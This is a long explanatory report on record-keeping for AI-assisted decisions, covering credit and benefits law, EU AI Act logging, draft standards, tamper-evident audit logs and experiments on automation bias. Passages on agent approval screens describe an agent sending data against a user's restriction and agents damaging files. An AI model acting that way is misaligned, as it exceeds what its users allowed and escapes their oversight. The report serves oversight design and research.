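In the United States, the most detailed duty to explain an automated decision concerns credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the decision. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It also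 advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary accepts more than one way of picking the reasons from a score. A lender may find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons for the same score from the same model. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 20 for time in her present job. People who only just passed averaged 25 and 30, so she falls short by 15 points on income and 10 on time in the job, and income is the main reason. All applicants averaged 28 and 45, so she falls short by 18 and 25, and time in the job is the main reason. A lender that wants to defend its stated reasons later should therefore save the method and the averages along with the score, although the regulation does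 not name these as fields.

Regulation B generally requires a consumer lender to keep the application, the recorded information used to evaluate it, and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. A period that long would easily cover the eight months between the claimant's stopped payment and her letter. The "recorded information used" plainly includes a credit report. It arguably also includes the instructions and guidance sent to a language model, but that is an interpretation.

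The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 applying these rules to complex algorithms and AI. The duty to give the actual reasons comes from the regulation and its commentary, so it does not depend on those circulars.

Regulation B covers credit applicants, so it would not help a benefits claimant. In a benefits case, an American court would start from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court required states to give timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to be heard, before ending someone's welfare payments. Some states have added record-keeping rules for particular fields. Since October 2025, for example, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

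### From legal demand to stored field

If we turn each legal text's duty to state facts into a list of things to save, the lists overlap a good deal. The middle column below gives the closest explicit requirement, and the right-hand column is inference.

| Field | Explicit legal demand | What to store in order to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Input values as used | GDPR: access to one's personal data. France: the data processed | The values that the model received, since staff may later correct the case file |
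| Data source | GDPR: available information on the source. France: the sources of the data | The register, document or person that supplied each value, and when |
| Served model | None by name | The model and version that the response reported, to establish the procedure "actually applied" |
| Configuration | France: parameters, weighting and operations | The instructions, settings, retrieved guidance, tools and harness version for that request |
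| Score | GDPR: access to a profile that the controller has produced | The score at the moment of decision, before any recalculation |
| Threshold | France: parameters applied to the person's situation | The limit in force for that decision, including any manual change |
| Main reasons | Regulation B: specific principal reasons. AI Act: main elements of the decision | The reasons and the method that selected them, with any reference values |
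| Human contribution | AI Act: the role of the AI system. France: the degree and manner of the algorithm's contribution | What the approver saw, what she did and what authority she had |
| Final outcome | AI Act: the decision taken. Regulation B: notice of the action taken | The action itself, its time, and any difference from the model's proposal |

The served model is the only item in the table without an explicit requirement. However, the other items partly depend on it, because a score or a list of reasons accurately describes the decision only if it came from the model version that produced the decision.

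### The letter about the stopped payment

With such a record, the office could send the claimant a short letter explaining that it stopped her payment because the payroll register showed undeclared earnings of 600 a month, above the limit of 400. The letter could say that the office's software found the entry and proposed the stop, and that a caseworker approved it after reading a summary that did not show the employer's name. It could also tell her that if the earnings are not hers, she can send payslips or ask the office to check the register entry.

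The most useful part for her is the source of the figure. If the entry belongs to someone with a similar name, she can have it corrected without understanding anything about the model. The sentence about the caseworker also matters, because she learns from it that nobody compared the employer's name with her file.

The office might want to add that it would not have stopped the payment if her earnings had been below 400. The Court of Justice was willing to accept this kind of explanation, but the office needs evidence that the statement is true. If a fixed rule compares earnings with the limit, the office can check the rule. If the language model weighed her earnings along with other facts, the office would have to test the March version several times with a lower figure before telling her this.

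In reality, the office has only its case file and deployment log. It can state who approved the stop and when. It may find the payroll entry as it stands now, but it cannot show that this entry was in the model's input on 4 March or that it was the reason for the proposal. If the office writes the same letter anyway, it will present a plausible reason as the actual one.

The office could also have a caseworker review all the evidence and decide the case again. This may help the claimant more than a perfect account of the March decision, since it could restore her payment within days. But she would get reasons only for the new decision. If the March decision was wrong, she may still want arrears or an apology, and the office would still not know how many other people had lost payments in the same way.

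### What a version number is for

The office may have a legal reason to record that "claude-sonnet-4-6" and version 3.1 of the casework software handled a claimant's file, even though the claimant has no use for that information. Putting it in the letter to her could work against the GDPR's requirement that explanations be concise and intelligible.

But others besides the claimant may need to rely on the explanation. CK had been told about her "equal weighting" in plain language, but the account did not match the result. An authority investigating such a mismatch would need to know which procedure had run so that it could check the explanation against that procedure. If two scoring models gave the same score for different reasons, a letter based on either would look equally convincing, and the authority would need the model version to tell which letter was true.

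The model version matters less where a legal rule fully determines the result. If earnings above 400 always end the entitlement, a tribunal can check the figure and the rule and uphold the decision to end it, whichever model proposed it. The version matters most where the proposal depended on something like judgement, such as a finding that a claimant's explanation for a late form was not credible. No rule exists to check such a result against, and the stated reasons can be tested only against the model and configuration that produced the proposal.

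## Sector rules and logging standards, and the record they add up to

None of the laws on explanations requires the office to store the model version, but some sector rules call for recording it with each operation. Others call only for a history of changes, so the office would again have to match dates against a list of releases to work out which version ran.

### Version with each operation, or a history of changes

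UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. Each car must carry a recorder that stores events such as the system switching on, prompting the driver to take over or starting an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator must be able to identify the software version present at each event. This is easier in a car than in the benefits office, which may run two versions at once and whose model is on another company's servers. A car has one copy of the driving software, and an update replaces it at a definite moment, so even a dated list of the car's updates could identify the version.

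When investment firms in the EU report trades to regulators, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590 requires them to identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the firm and the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. The firm assigns each algorithm an identifier, which it must use consistently and cannot reuse for another algorithm. But the identifier can stand for either a trading strategy or a particular set of program code, so a firm can apparently correct a program without changing its identifier. The regulator then learns which algorithm traded, but perhaps not which version. Such an identifier might not have distinguished Knight Capital's eighth server from the other seven, since all eight ran SMARS.

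The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results before they put a system into use. GCcollab's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a document on the government's collaboration site, contains the questions from spring 2025. One is whether there is an up-to-date log of changes to the model and the system. Another is whether the audit trail, the stored history of the system's decisions, identifies "precisely which version of the system was used for each decision it supports". Whoever wrote the form evidently thought a department could keep a change log without recording which version was used for each decision.

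The form also has questions on whether the audit trail captures every recommendation, identifies the authorised decision-maker and helps to generate an explanation, and on whether the department logs when someone overrides the system. It gives disability and housing benefits as examples and includes systems that only support an officer, so it would cover a case like the stopped payment. But these are yes-or-no questions, and a department can answer "no". "Version of the system" is also loose, because an office could truthfully record version 3.1 for every decision even after the model alias it used began pointing to a new model. None of the questions about the audit trail covers what the decision-maker saw.

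The Canadian directive also requires a department that uses proprietary software to obtain and safeguard every released version, and the government keeps the right to test those versions for an audit, investigation or court case. A department with version 3.1 in its archive could run it again, which it could not do with the version number alone. But a company that sells access to a model on its own servers is unlikely to hand over the weights, so the department would probably have only the model's name.

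In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to its manufacturing guide for medicines, and the consultation closed that October. The draft relies on change control, in which somebody assesses and approves each change, and on measures to detect unauthorised changes. It limits critical uses to models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input, which rules out language models for those uses. A history of changes is more useful under these limits, because the factory controls the model and can retest the old version.

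### The AI Act's logging articles

The AI Act's logging rules name no version field. As the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out, high-risk systems must allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its release and to monitor its operation. Only remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces, has a list of minimum contents:

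- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Even this list has no version, and a benefits system has no list at all.

A claimant's lawyer could still argue that Article 12 implies a requirement to record which version performed each operation. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a tribunal might decide that a system for stopping payments is not traceable if nobody can tell which version ran. The reference to substantial modifications is weaker support, because a deployment log with a single entry on the day of each change would probably satisfy it.

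The Act's rules on technical documentation do cover versions. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, the versions of relevant software, the changes made during the system's life, and a basic description of the user interface. An investigator could learn from these documents which versions existed and roughly what caseworkers' screens looked like, but would need a record saved on 4 March to connect either to this claimant.

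Article 12 covers what a system must be able to log, and Articles 19 and 26 cover who keeps the logs. The Act's "provider" is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, here the maker of the casework software, which need not be the company that runs the model. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system, here the benefits office. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, quotes Articles 19 and 26 in a non-binding guide to record-keeping. Providers and deployers must keep automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

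For systems of this kind, these duties start in December 2027. If they had already applied on 4 March, an office that kept logs only for the six-month minimum could have deleted the claimant's on 4 September, before she wrote in November. The office would then have to defend six months as an appropriate period for decisions that people can challenge later. The duty to keep logs also covers only those "under their control". The company that runs the model has the best evidence of which model and server answered, but the office and the software maker may control none of it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page contains no duty for the office to obtain a supplier's logs. The office can avoid the problem by copying each response into its own records when it arrives.

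If each of these approaches had applied to the benefits office, the office could have established different facts about 4 March:

| Approach | What the office could establish |
|---|---|
| Automated driving | The version of its software at the moment of the proposal |
| Securities trading | That a particular algorithm proposed the stop and a named caseworker decided it, but perhaps not the version |
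| Canadian questionnaire, if the office answered "yes" | Casework software 3.1, and the model version if the office counts the model as part of the system |
| Draft rules for medicines | The approved version, provided that the controls had prevented or detected any other change |
| AI Act | Which versions existed and how they differed, with no certain link to this case |

### Standards that are still drafts

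Standards bodies are writing the detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that refers to it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical detail and the European one connects it to the Act. A company that follows the finished European standard will be presumed to comply.

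According to Smith, neither standard was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. The cover of ISO/IEC 24970's previous international draft (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025) gives the voting period as 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026.

*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, describes the international draft as of December 2025. Under the draft, software would log events during normal operation, automated checks and human interventions. The entries would contain times, component identifiers, user identities where privacy allows, and details of errors, including retries and fallbacks. The draft did not require a fixed set of fields or a fixed format, though an annex offered a sample schema.

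VDE's summary doesn't mention a model version. "Component identifiers" could include one, but an office might think recording "language model" is enough. The entry on fallbacks is useful, but it comes under error handling, and software might not treat a fallback that works as intended as an error. Two systems could probably follow the same standard and still differ in whether anyone could later identify the served model.

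### Formats that software can use now

OpenTelemetry's conventions and Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, both have separate fields for the requested model and the served model. An office could copy these fields from either one, but it would have to add fields for the legal rule, the approval and the outcome.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format specifically for recording what AI agents do. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The index entry for the first version, from March 2026, lists it as an individual draft outside the IETF's publication streams. Sharif revised it on 19 August, and that version expires in February 2027 unless it is replaced.

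The format has twelve compulsory fields, including the time, the agent's name, the kind of action, the outcome and the version of the agent's software. It therefore meets the test of requiring a version with each operation, at least for the software. The model is optional and has only one field, so a record could contain the requested name, the served name or nothing. A field for human intervention is also optional. When an agent refers a decision to a person, the software can save a digest (a short fingerprint computed from data) of what it sent them, but the format has no closer record of what the caseworker saw.

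Companies should be careful with the draft's claims about the law. It says Article 12 requires logs to follow recognised standards, but the article contains no such requirement. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, when the standard covers logging. The compliance checklist in Sharif's first version treats the "reference database" in Article 12 as the agent's name, version and model, but the term refers to the database that a biometric system searches for a match. Those fields may still be useful, but filling them in doesn't establish compliance.

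*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more broadly that technical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient where people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or from how people carry out their oversight. In the stopped-payment case, a perfect log of the model's work could still fail to show whether the caseworker had any real chance to notice the mistake.

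### The record of the stopped payment

None of these rules or formats is enough alone, but the benefits office can combine them. In the example, the office's own scoring model gives the case a risk score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reads the file, searches the payroll register and proposes the stop. Suppose a second language model shortens that proposal into the summary on the caseworker's screen. A complete record would have these fields:

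| Field | Entry for 4 March | Who fills it, and when | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation and step numbers | One number for the whole operation and one for each step | Casework software, at the start | Whole |
| Times | Start and end of each step, in UTC | The server running the step | Whole |
| Software version | Casework software 3.1 and its harness, the server and any feature flags | The running program, before the first model call | Whole, with a digest of the program files |
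| Requested model | "claude-sonnet-4-6" | Casework software, before the call | Whole |
| Served model | The name in the response, every attempt, and the response's identifier | The provider reports them, and the casework software copies them when the response ends | Whole |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature and available tools | Casework software, before the call | Whole |
| Instructions and guidance | The exact texts that the software sent | Casework software, before the call | Digest, with one full copy in a shared store |
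| Claimant's data | Her declaration and its source | Casework software, as it assembles the input | Whole in a restricted store, with a digest in the record |
| Tool calls | The register search, the tool's version and the entry showing 600 a month | The harness, at each call and reply | As for the claimant's data |
| Score and threshold | 0.83 against 0.80 | The scoring program, when it calculates the score | Whole, with a digest of the archived scoring model |
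| Model's output | The full text of the proposal | Casework software, when the response ends | As for the claimant's data |
| Rule and reasons | Earnings above the limit of 400, and how the software selected that reason | Casework software, with the proposal | Whole |
| Approval record | The caseworker, what she saw and what she did | The approval screen's software, as she works | Whole in a restricted store, with a digest in the record |
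| Outcome | The payment stopped, and when | The payment system, afterwards | Whole |
| Integrity | Digest of the previous record, and the name of the program that wrote this one | The logging service, as it adds the record | Whole |

The model name in the record never comes from the model's own output, because models are unreliable at identifying themselves. The software version comes from the program that ran, not from a settings file.

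Agents should not write their own records either. Sharif recommends a separate recorder for agents at higher levels of trust, such as a gateway that all their requests pass through. In IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another Internet-Draft, the platform that runs the log signs each entry so that an agent cannot forge its own history. A gateway at the benefits office could copy every request to the provider and every response. It would not record what was on the caseworker's screen or an engineer changing a threshold on a server, so the table lists several writers.

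For high-risk systems, Sharif requires one record before an agent changes anything outside itself and another afterwards. The casework software would save the proposal and the approval before it sent the payment instruction, then save the payment system's reply. If the software crashed in between, the office would find an approval with no outcome and know to check the payment. Each record is labelled as coming before or after the action, but whoever writes the record also writes the label, so it needs independent evidence of the time, such as a timestamp from an outside service.

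### Linking the steps

The operation involved three models, so the office needs to know which earlier outputs each step used. The summary came from the proposal, and the proposal came from the declaration, the register entry and perhaps the risk score. If the employer's name was missing from the caseworker's summary, an investigator could follow these links backwards. If the name was in the proposal, the second language model dropped it. If it was in the register entry but not the proposal, the first language model left it out. If it was missing from the register's reply, neither model was at fault.

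In Sharif's format, each record refers to the one before it. This shows the order of the records, which can differ from how information passed between steps. For example, the scoring program's record might come just before the register search's, although the search doesn't use the score. The format does link each tool's reply to the call that produced it, and it puts parallel work in separate sessions with a reference between them. The office would still need another field listing which earlier steps' outputs each step received.

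The steps may also happen at different organisations. Another IETF draft proposes a way to link records of what someone intended, whom they delegated it to, who authorised it and what the software did, even when separate systems hold those records. For the benefits office, the simplest way to link its records is to send its operation number with each request to the payment system and the register, and save the identifiers they return.

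### When the provider does not disclose a value

An empty field is ambiguous. If the temperature is blank, the software may not have sent one, the provider may have kept its value secret, or the office may have lost it. The record should use a different entry for each situation:

- "Not sent" means that the office left the choice to the provider. The record can add the provider's documented default for that date, marked as coming from the documentation.
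- "Not disclosed" means that a value exists but the provider does not reveal it, such as the version of its safety classifier.
- "Not applicable" means that there was nothing to record, such as the second model in an operation with no fallback.
- "Not captured" means that the value was available and the office's software failed to save it.

If a detail is marked "not disclosed", the office can ask the provider for it, quoting the response identifier, though the provider may refuse or may have deleted its logs. "Not captured" means the office's own software has a fault, which probably affects other claimants' records.

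The record should also distinguish what the office observed from what someone else reported. For the served model, writing "claude-sonnet-4-6, reported by provider" takes only a few extra characters and keeps a later reader from assuming that the office independently checked the weights.

### Storage cost

Records that contain mainly digests are small. In the first version of the draft, Sharif estimates 800 to 2,000 bytes for a record with optional fields. An agent that produced 10,000 records a day would need about 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes of storage a year, before compression.

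The full texts take much more space. Suppose the office makes 10,000 decisions a day, each with 100 kilobytes of input and output, for a total of 1 gigabyte a day or 365 gigabytes a year. If 80 of the 100 kilobytes are instructions and guidance that rarely change, the office can store each version once and save only its digest with each decision. That reduces storage to about 20 kilobytes a decision, or 73 gigabytes a year, which would fit on an ordinary laptop.

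Agents add another kind of repetition, because the software usually resends the whole conversation with every call. If an agent makes 30 calls and each adds 4 kilobytes, the inputs total 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 1,860 kilobytes. Storing each piece once takes 120 kilobytes, but the record must then list the pieces in the order the software sent them, so that someone can rebuild the exact input for any call.

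Storage cost is a weak objection to keeping text records. Building the software, controlling who can read the records and answering requests about them probably cost more. These costs are harder to estimate, and they grow with the amount of personal data.

### Personal data and erasure

A complete record contains the claimant's earnings, her explanations and possibly her health information, and shows how a named caseworker worked. Sharif addresses this by banning raw inputs and outputs from the audit records and storing digests instead. Organisations that need the raw data must keep it in a separate system with its own access controls.

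An office that kept only the digests could not explain its decision to the claimant, including which earnings figure counted against her. A digest is a string of 64 random-looking characters that can be used to check a copy of a text, but nobody can read the text from it. The office also needs the separate store, with a rule that most staff can see the version and outcome fields but only those handling a challenge can open her data.

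Digests also protect privacy less than they seem to. Sharif describes a digest of the full content as impossible to reverse, which is fair for a long, unpredictable text, but a short or predictable value can be found by guessing. If the record contains a digest of only the claimant's monthly earnings, someone could compute the digest of every whole number from 0 to 5,000 and look for a match. At Sharif's estimate of 0.01 milliseconds per digest, this would take about a twentieth of a second. The office can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before computing the digest, and storing that number with the data in the restricted store.

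The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions, including for legal duties and legal claims, so the office may not have to delete the March record while the claimant can still challenge the decision. The AI Act requires some personal data to be retained, at least for biometric systems, whose logs must contain the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified it. This contradicts Sharif's argument that erasure is compatible with the Act because the Act does not require anyone to retain personal data.

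When the office does have to erase a record, Sharif proposes replacing it with a "tombstone", an entry that keeps the original number and time and gives the reason for the deletion. The tombstone also keeps the original record's digest, so that the next record still has a digest to match. But a dishonest employee could also create a tombstone, copying the digest from the next record and entering "erasure request" as the reason. An auditor would see that somebody had deleted the record but could not tell whether the claimant had requested the deletion.

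A better arrangement keeps personal data out of the permanent log from the start. The office encrypts each claimant's data in the restricted store with a separate key, and the log contains only digests made with random numbers. To erase the data, the office destroys the key and the random numbers, and the log does not change. Whether the remaining digests count as personal data is a legal question. Sharif advises organisations to treat records as personal if they contain personal data "even in hashed form", which is a sensible precaution.

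### Trade secrets

The maker of the casework software may refuse to show the office its standing instructions, because a competitor could copy them. It can still commit to them in a way that others can check later. On release day, it computes a digest of the instructions together with a random number, gives the digest to the office and keeps the text. The software then saves the digest of the instructions it loads for each decision. If a data protection authority investigates in November, the maker shows it the text and the random number, and the authority recomputes the digest.

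A match shows that the text is the one the maker committed to in February. It is evidence about the March decision only because the running program also saved a digest, and an investigator might have to examine the program to confirm that it saved the digest correctly. The method also fails if the maker loses the text, so the office's contract should require the maker to keep it for as long as claimants can bring challenges.

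Canada deals with secrecy through procurement. The GCcollab questionnaire asks whether the algorithm will be a trade secret, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to secure the government's right to have outsiders review proprietary software. A small benefits office has less bargaining power than a national government, and a large model provider may refuse such terms. The office could then record "not disclosed" and decide whether to keep using that provider for decisions it may have to defend.

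### Altered logs

A tribunal might ask how it can know that nobody changed the record after the claimant complained. Append-only storage offers partial assurance because it accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. If the office learns in April that the earnings belonged to someone else, it adds a correction that refers to the March entry, so a reader can see both what the office believed in March and what it learned later. Append-only storage prevents accidental changes and casual tampering, but an administrator who controls the machine may be able to replace the whole log.

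Chained digests make changes detectable. Sharif's version works as follows:

1. The software writes the first record in a standard form, with the fields always in the same order. Otherwise, the same facts could produce different digests.
2. It computes a digest of that record with SHA-256, a widely used method that gives 64 characters for an input of any length.
3. It puts this digest in the second record, then computes the second record's digest, which therefore depends on the first record as well.
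4. It continues in this way for every later record. In symbols, record N contains SHA-256(record N−1).

Suppose someone changes the earnings in the first record from 600 to 60. That record's digest changes and no longer matches the copy in the second record. If the forger corrects the copy, the second record's digest changes and no longer matches the copy in the third. To hide the change, the forger has to rebuild every later record in the chain.

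If all the office's records formed one chain, with 10,000 added each day, a forger in early November would have to rebuild every record written since 4 March, about 2.4 million in all. Sharif estimates that putting a record in standard form and computing its digest takes about 0.11 milliseconds, so the whole job would take less than five minutes. A chain alone therefore gives little protection against someone who controls the entire log.

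The protection comes from storing a digest where the forger can't reach it. Each evening, the office could send the latest digest to its auditor or to a time-stamping service, which signs it with the date. A forger in November could rebuild the chain, but its digest for 4 March would no longer match the auditor's copy. Sharif's format also allows digital signatures, which add one or two milliseconds to each record and help only if the forger doesn't have the signing key.

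Sharif's draft starts a new chain for each session (one continuous run of an agent). If someone deleted a whole session, a check of the remaining chains would find nothing wrong. The draft recommends, but does not require, storing a final digest for each session in a separate append-only system, which would reveal the gap. The office could also check the payment system for stopped payments that have no matching record in the log.

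Even when the office lodges its digests promptly, someone can change a record undetected before that evening's digest leaves the office. The chain also cannot show that the software recorded every event, or that an entry was accurate when written. If the register gave the wrong person's earnings on 4 March, or the provider reported the wrong model, an unbroken chain would show only that the office had preserved the mistake.

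## Experiments on how the display changes what people approve

What the caseworker saw is the hardest part of the record to capture. Software can copy a model's name from a response, but to preserve the display it must save the screen, along with the order and timing of what appeared. That effort is worthwhile only if the display affects decisions. Otherwise, the office could save just the proposal and the caseworker's click.

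Many of the relevant experiments concern automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they would have answered differently on their own. Much of the evidence comes from radiologists who, like the caseworker, decide what to do about something software has flagged.

### Telling approvers that the file will keep the AI's result

Few studies test record-keeping itself. One that does is *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" that they believed came from an AI program, though one of the researchers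 had chosen every verdict. Twelve verdicts were wrong: four cancers marked normal and eight healthy patients marked abnormal.

The AI gave the same verdicts in all three sessions. In one session the experimenter said the AI's results would stay on file, and in another that they would not. In the last session the results stayed on file and the screen also showed a box around any region the AI classified as suspicious. The table gives the radiologists' estimated error rates on the twelve cases.

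| Session | Missed cancers (4 cases) | Needless follow-up scans (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice from the AI had a large effect on the radiologists' decisions, and expecting the AI's result to be kept on file had a smaller one. When the radiologists expected the result to be kept, they ordered more needless scans (p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues assume that radiologists think it is safer to agree with an AI when its result is on record.

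The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had doubted the cover story and not noticed the difference between keeping and deleting. The remaining five together made 40 readings of the healthy patients in each session, so a gap of 5.5 percentage points is about two readings. None of them risked a lawsuit. The session with the box always came last, so practice may explain part of its lower error rates.

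The file in this experiment kept the AI's result but not what was on the radiologist's screen or how long she spent on it, so the study can't show how caseworkers would react to an office that logs the screen and the time. It does suggest that a caseworker who knows her refusals are on record may refuse less often. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article, notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images, so the experiment's setup is realistic.

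### How jurors judge a disagreement on file

Radiologists have some reason to worry about records showing that they disagreed with an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case description didn't mention AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it.

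When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

Bernstein and other colleagues then varied the radiologist's working method in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. When he had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when he had read it first without the AI and then with it. AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether reading twice would also help when the AI misses something.

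People who read a short summary may judge differently from jurors at a real trial. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that some legal systems leave liability to court-appointed experts. A benefits tribunal may be closer to those systems than to an American jury. Still, a radiologist can use this defence only if the record shows that he gave his own reading before he saw the AI's. Recording the order of these steps can therefore protect approvers as well as expose them to liability.

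### Advice before or after the approver's own judgment

When people see the AI's output also affects their decision. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding in 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's assessments together with each X-ray. The other group had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing the assessments, and could then revise it.

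The group that saw the AI's assessments from the start agreed with them more often, whether the assessments were right or wrong. Radiologists who decided before seeing the assessments rarely changed their minds, and when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Both groups took about the same time. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so the extra agreement slightly improved the first group's results. For life-threatening findings, it made very little difference whether radiologists saw the AI's assessment before or after deciding.

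The participants all worked for one company, and the researchers favoured X-rays on which experts had disagreed. Those cases probably left more room for influence. Earlier experiments with lay people had conflicting results. Fogliato and colleagues report that one found that deciding first reduced reliance on wrong advice, another found a marginal gain in accuracy, and a third, by Fogliato and other colleagues, detected no difference.

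At the benefits office, an image of the final screen, saved when the caseworker pressed "approve", would not show whether she had formed her own view before the proposal appeared, because the screen can look identical in either case.

### Displayed confidence

The screen in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment showed the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage and marked findings at 60% or above with a red triangle. Findings at 59% and 60% would therefore have looked quite different, although the AI's confidence in them was almost equal. Both groups eventually saw the percentages and triangles, so the experiment could not measure what effect these had.

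The reasons for recording how confidence was displayed are therefore mostly practical. The risk score of 0.83 in the office's records doesn't show whether the caseworker saw "0.83", the words "high confidence" or a red triangle. If she later says that she relied on the system's confidence, a tribunal will need to know how the screen displayed it.

### Explanations of wrong advice

Designers often add an explanation to a model's advice, hoping people will notice when the advice is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether this works with clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states. The clinicians diagnosed patients using case descriptions and an AI model's predictions. Some also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the medical image the model had used.

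Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a sound model's predictions with explanations. Predictions from systematically biased models made them less accurate than they had been without AI. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, yet clinicians' accuracy did not recover. It improved by only 2.3 points with the explanations, which could be chance.

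More recent results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate when highlighting was added, but the gain from highlighting was not statistically significant. By contrast, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) reports that explanations of an AI's wrong answers led lay readers of radiology reports to correct their own wrong answers. The participants and tasks differ too much to show which result would apply to caseworkers.

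The office should record the explanation even if explanations don't help people on average, because a tribunal may care whether this one gave the caseworker the means to spot the mistake.

People do not always defer to a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given it. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI first, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms. The scans included unusually many cancers, so the readers may have been especially alert.

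### What people see before an agent acts

Software agents often give people very little information when asking for permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

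Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better approval screens help. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

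| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the row above, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

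Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The last two screens contained the same facts, arranged differently. The adjusted difference in unsafe approvals between them was 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more), so the arrangement may have made no difference. The study was exploratory. Where a violation depended on several linked steps, people did equally badly with both screens, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

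The more detailed screens also made people refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose the benefits office had 1,000 proposals, 10 of them wrong, and the same rates applied. Caseworkers with the short description would approve between five and six of the wrong proposals and refuse about 83 good ones, while those with the fullest screen would approve between two and three and refuse about 140. The rates would probably change in practice, because people who rarely see a bad request behave differently from people who see one half the time.

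### The same prompt under different rules

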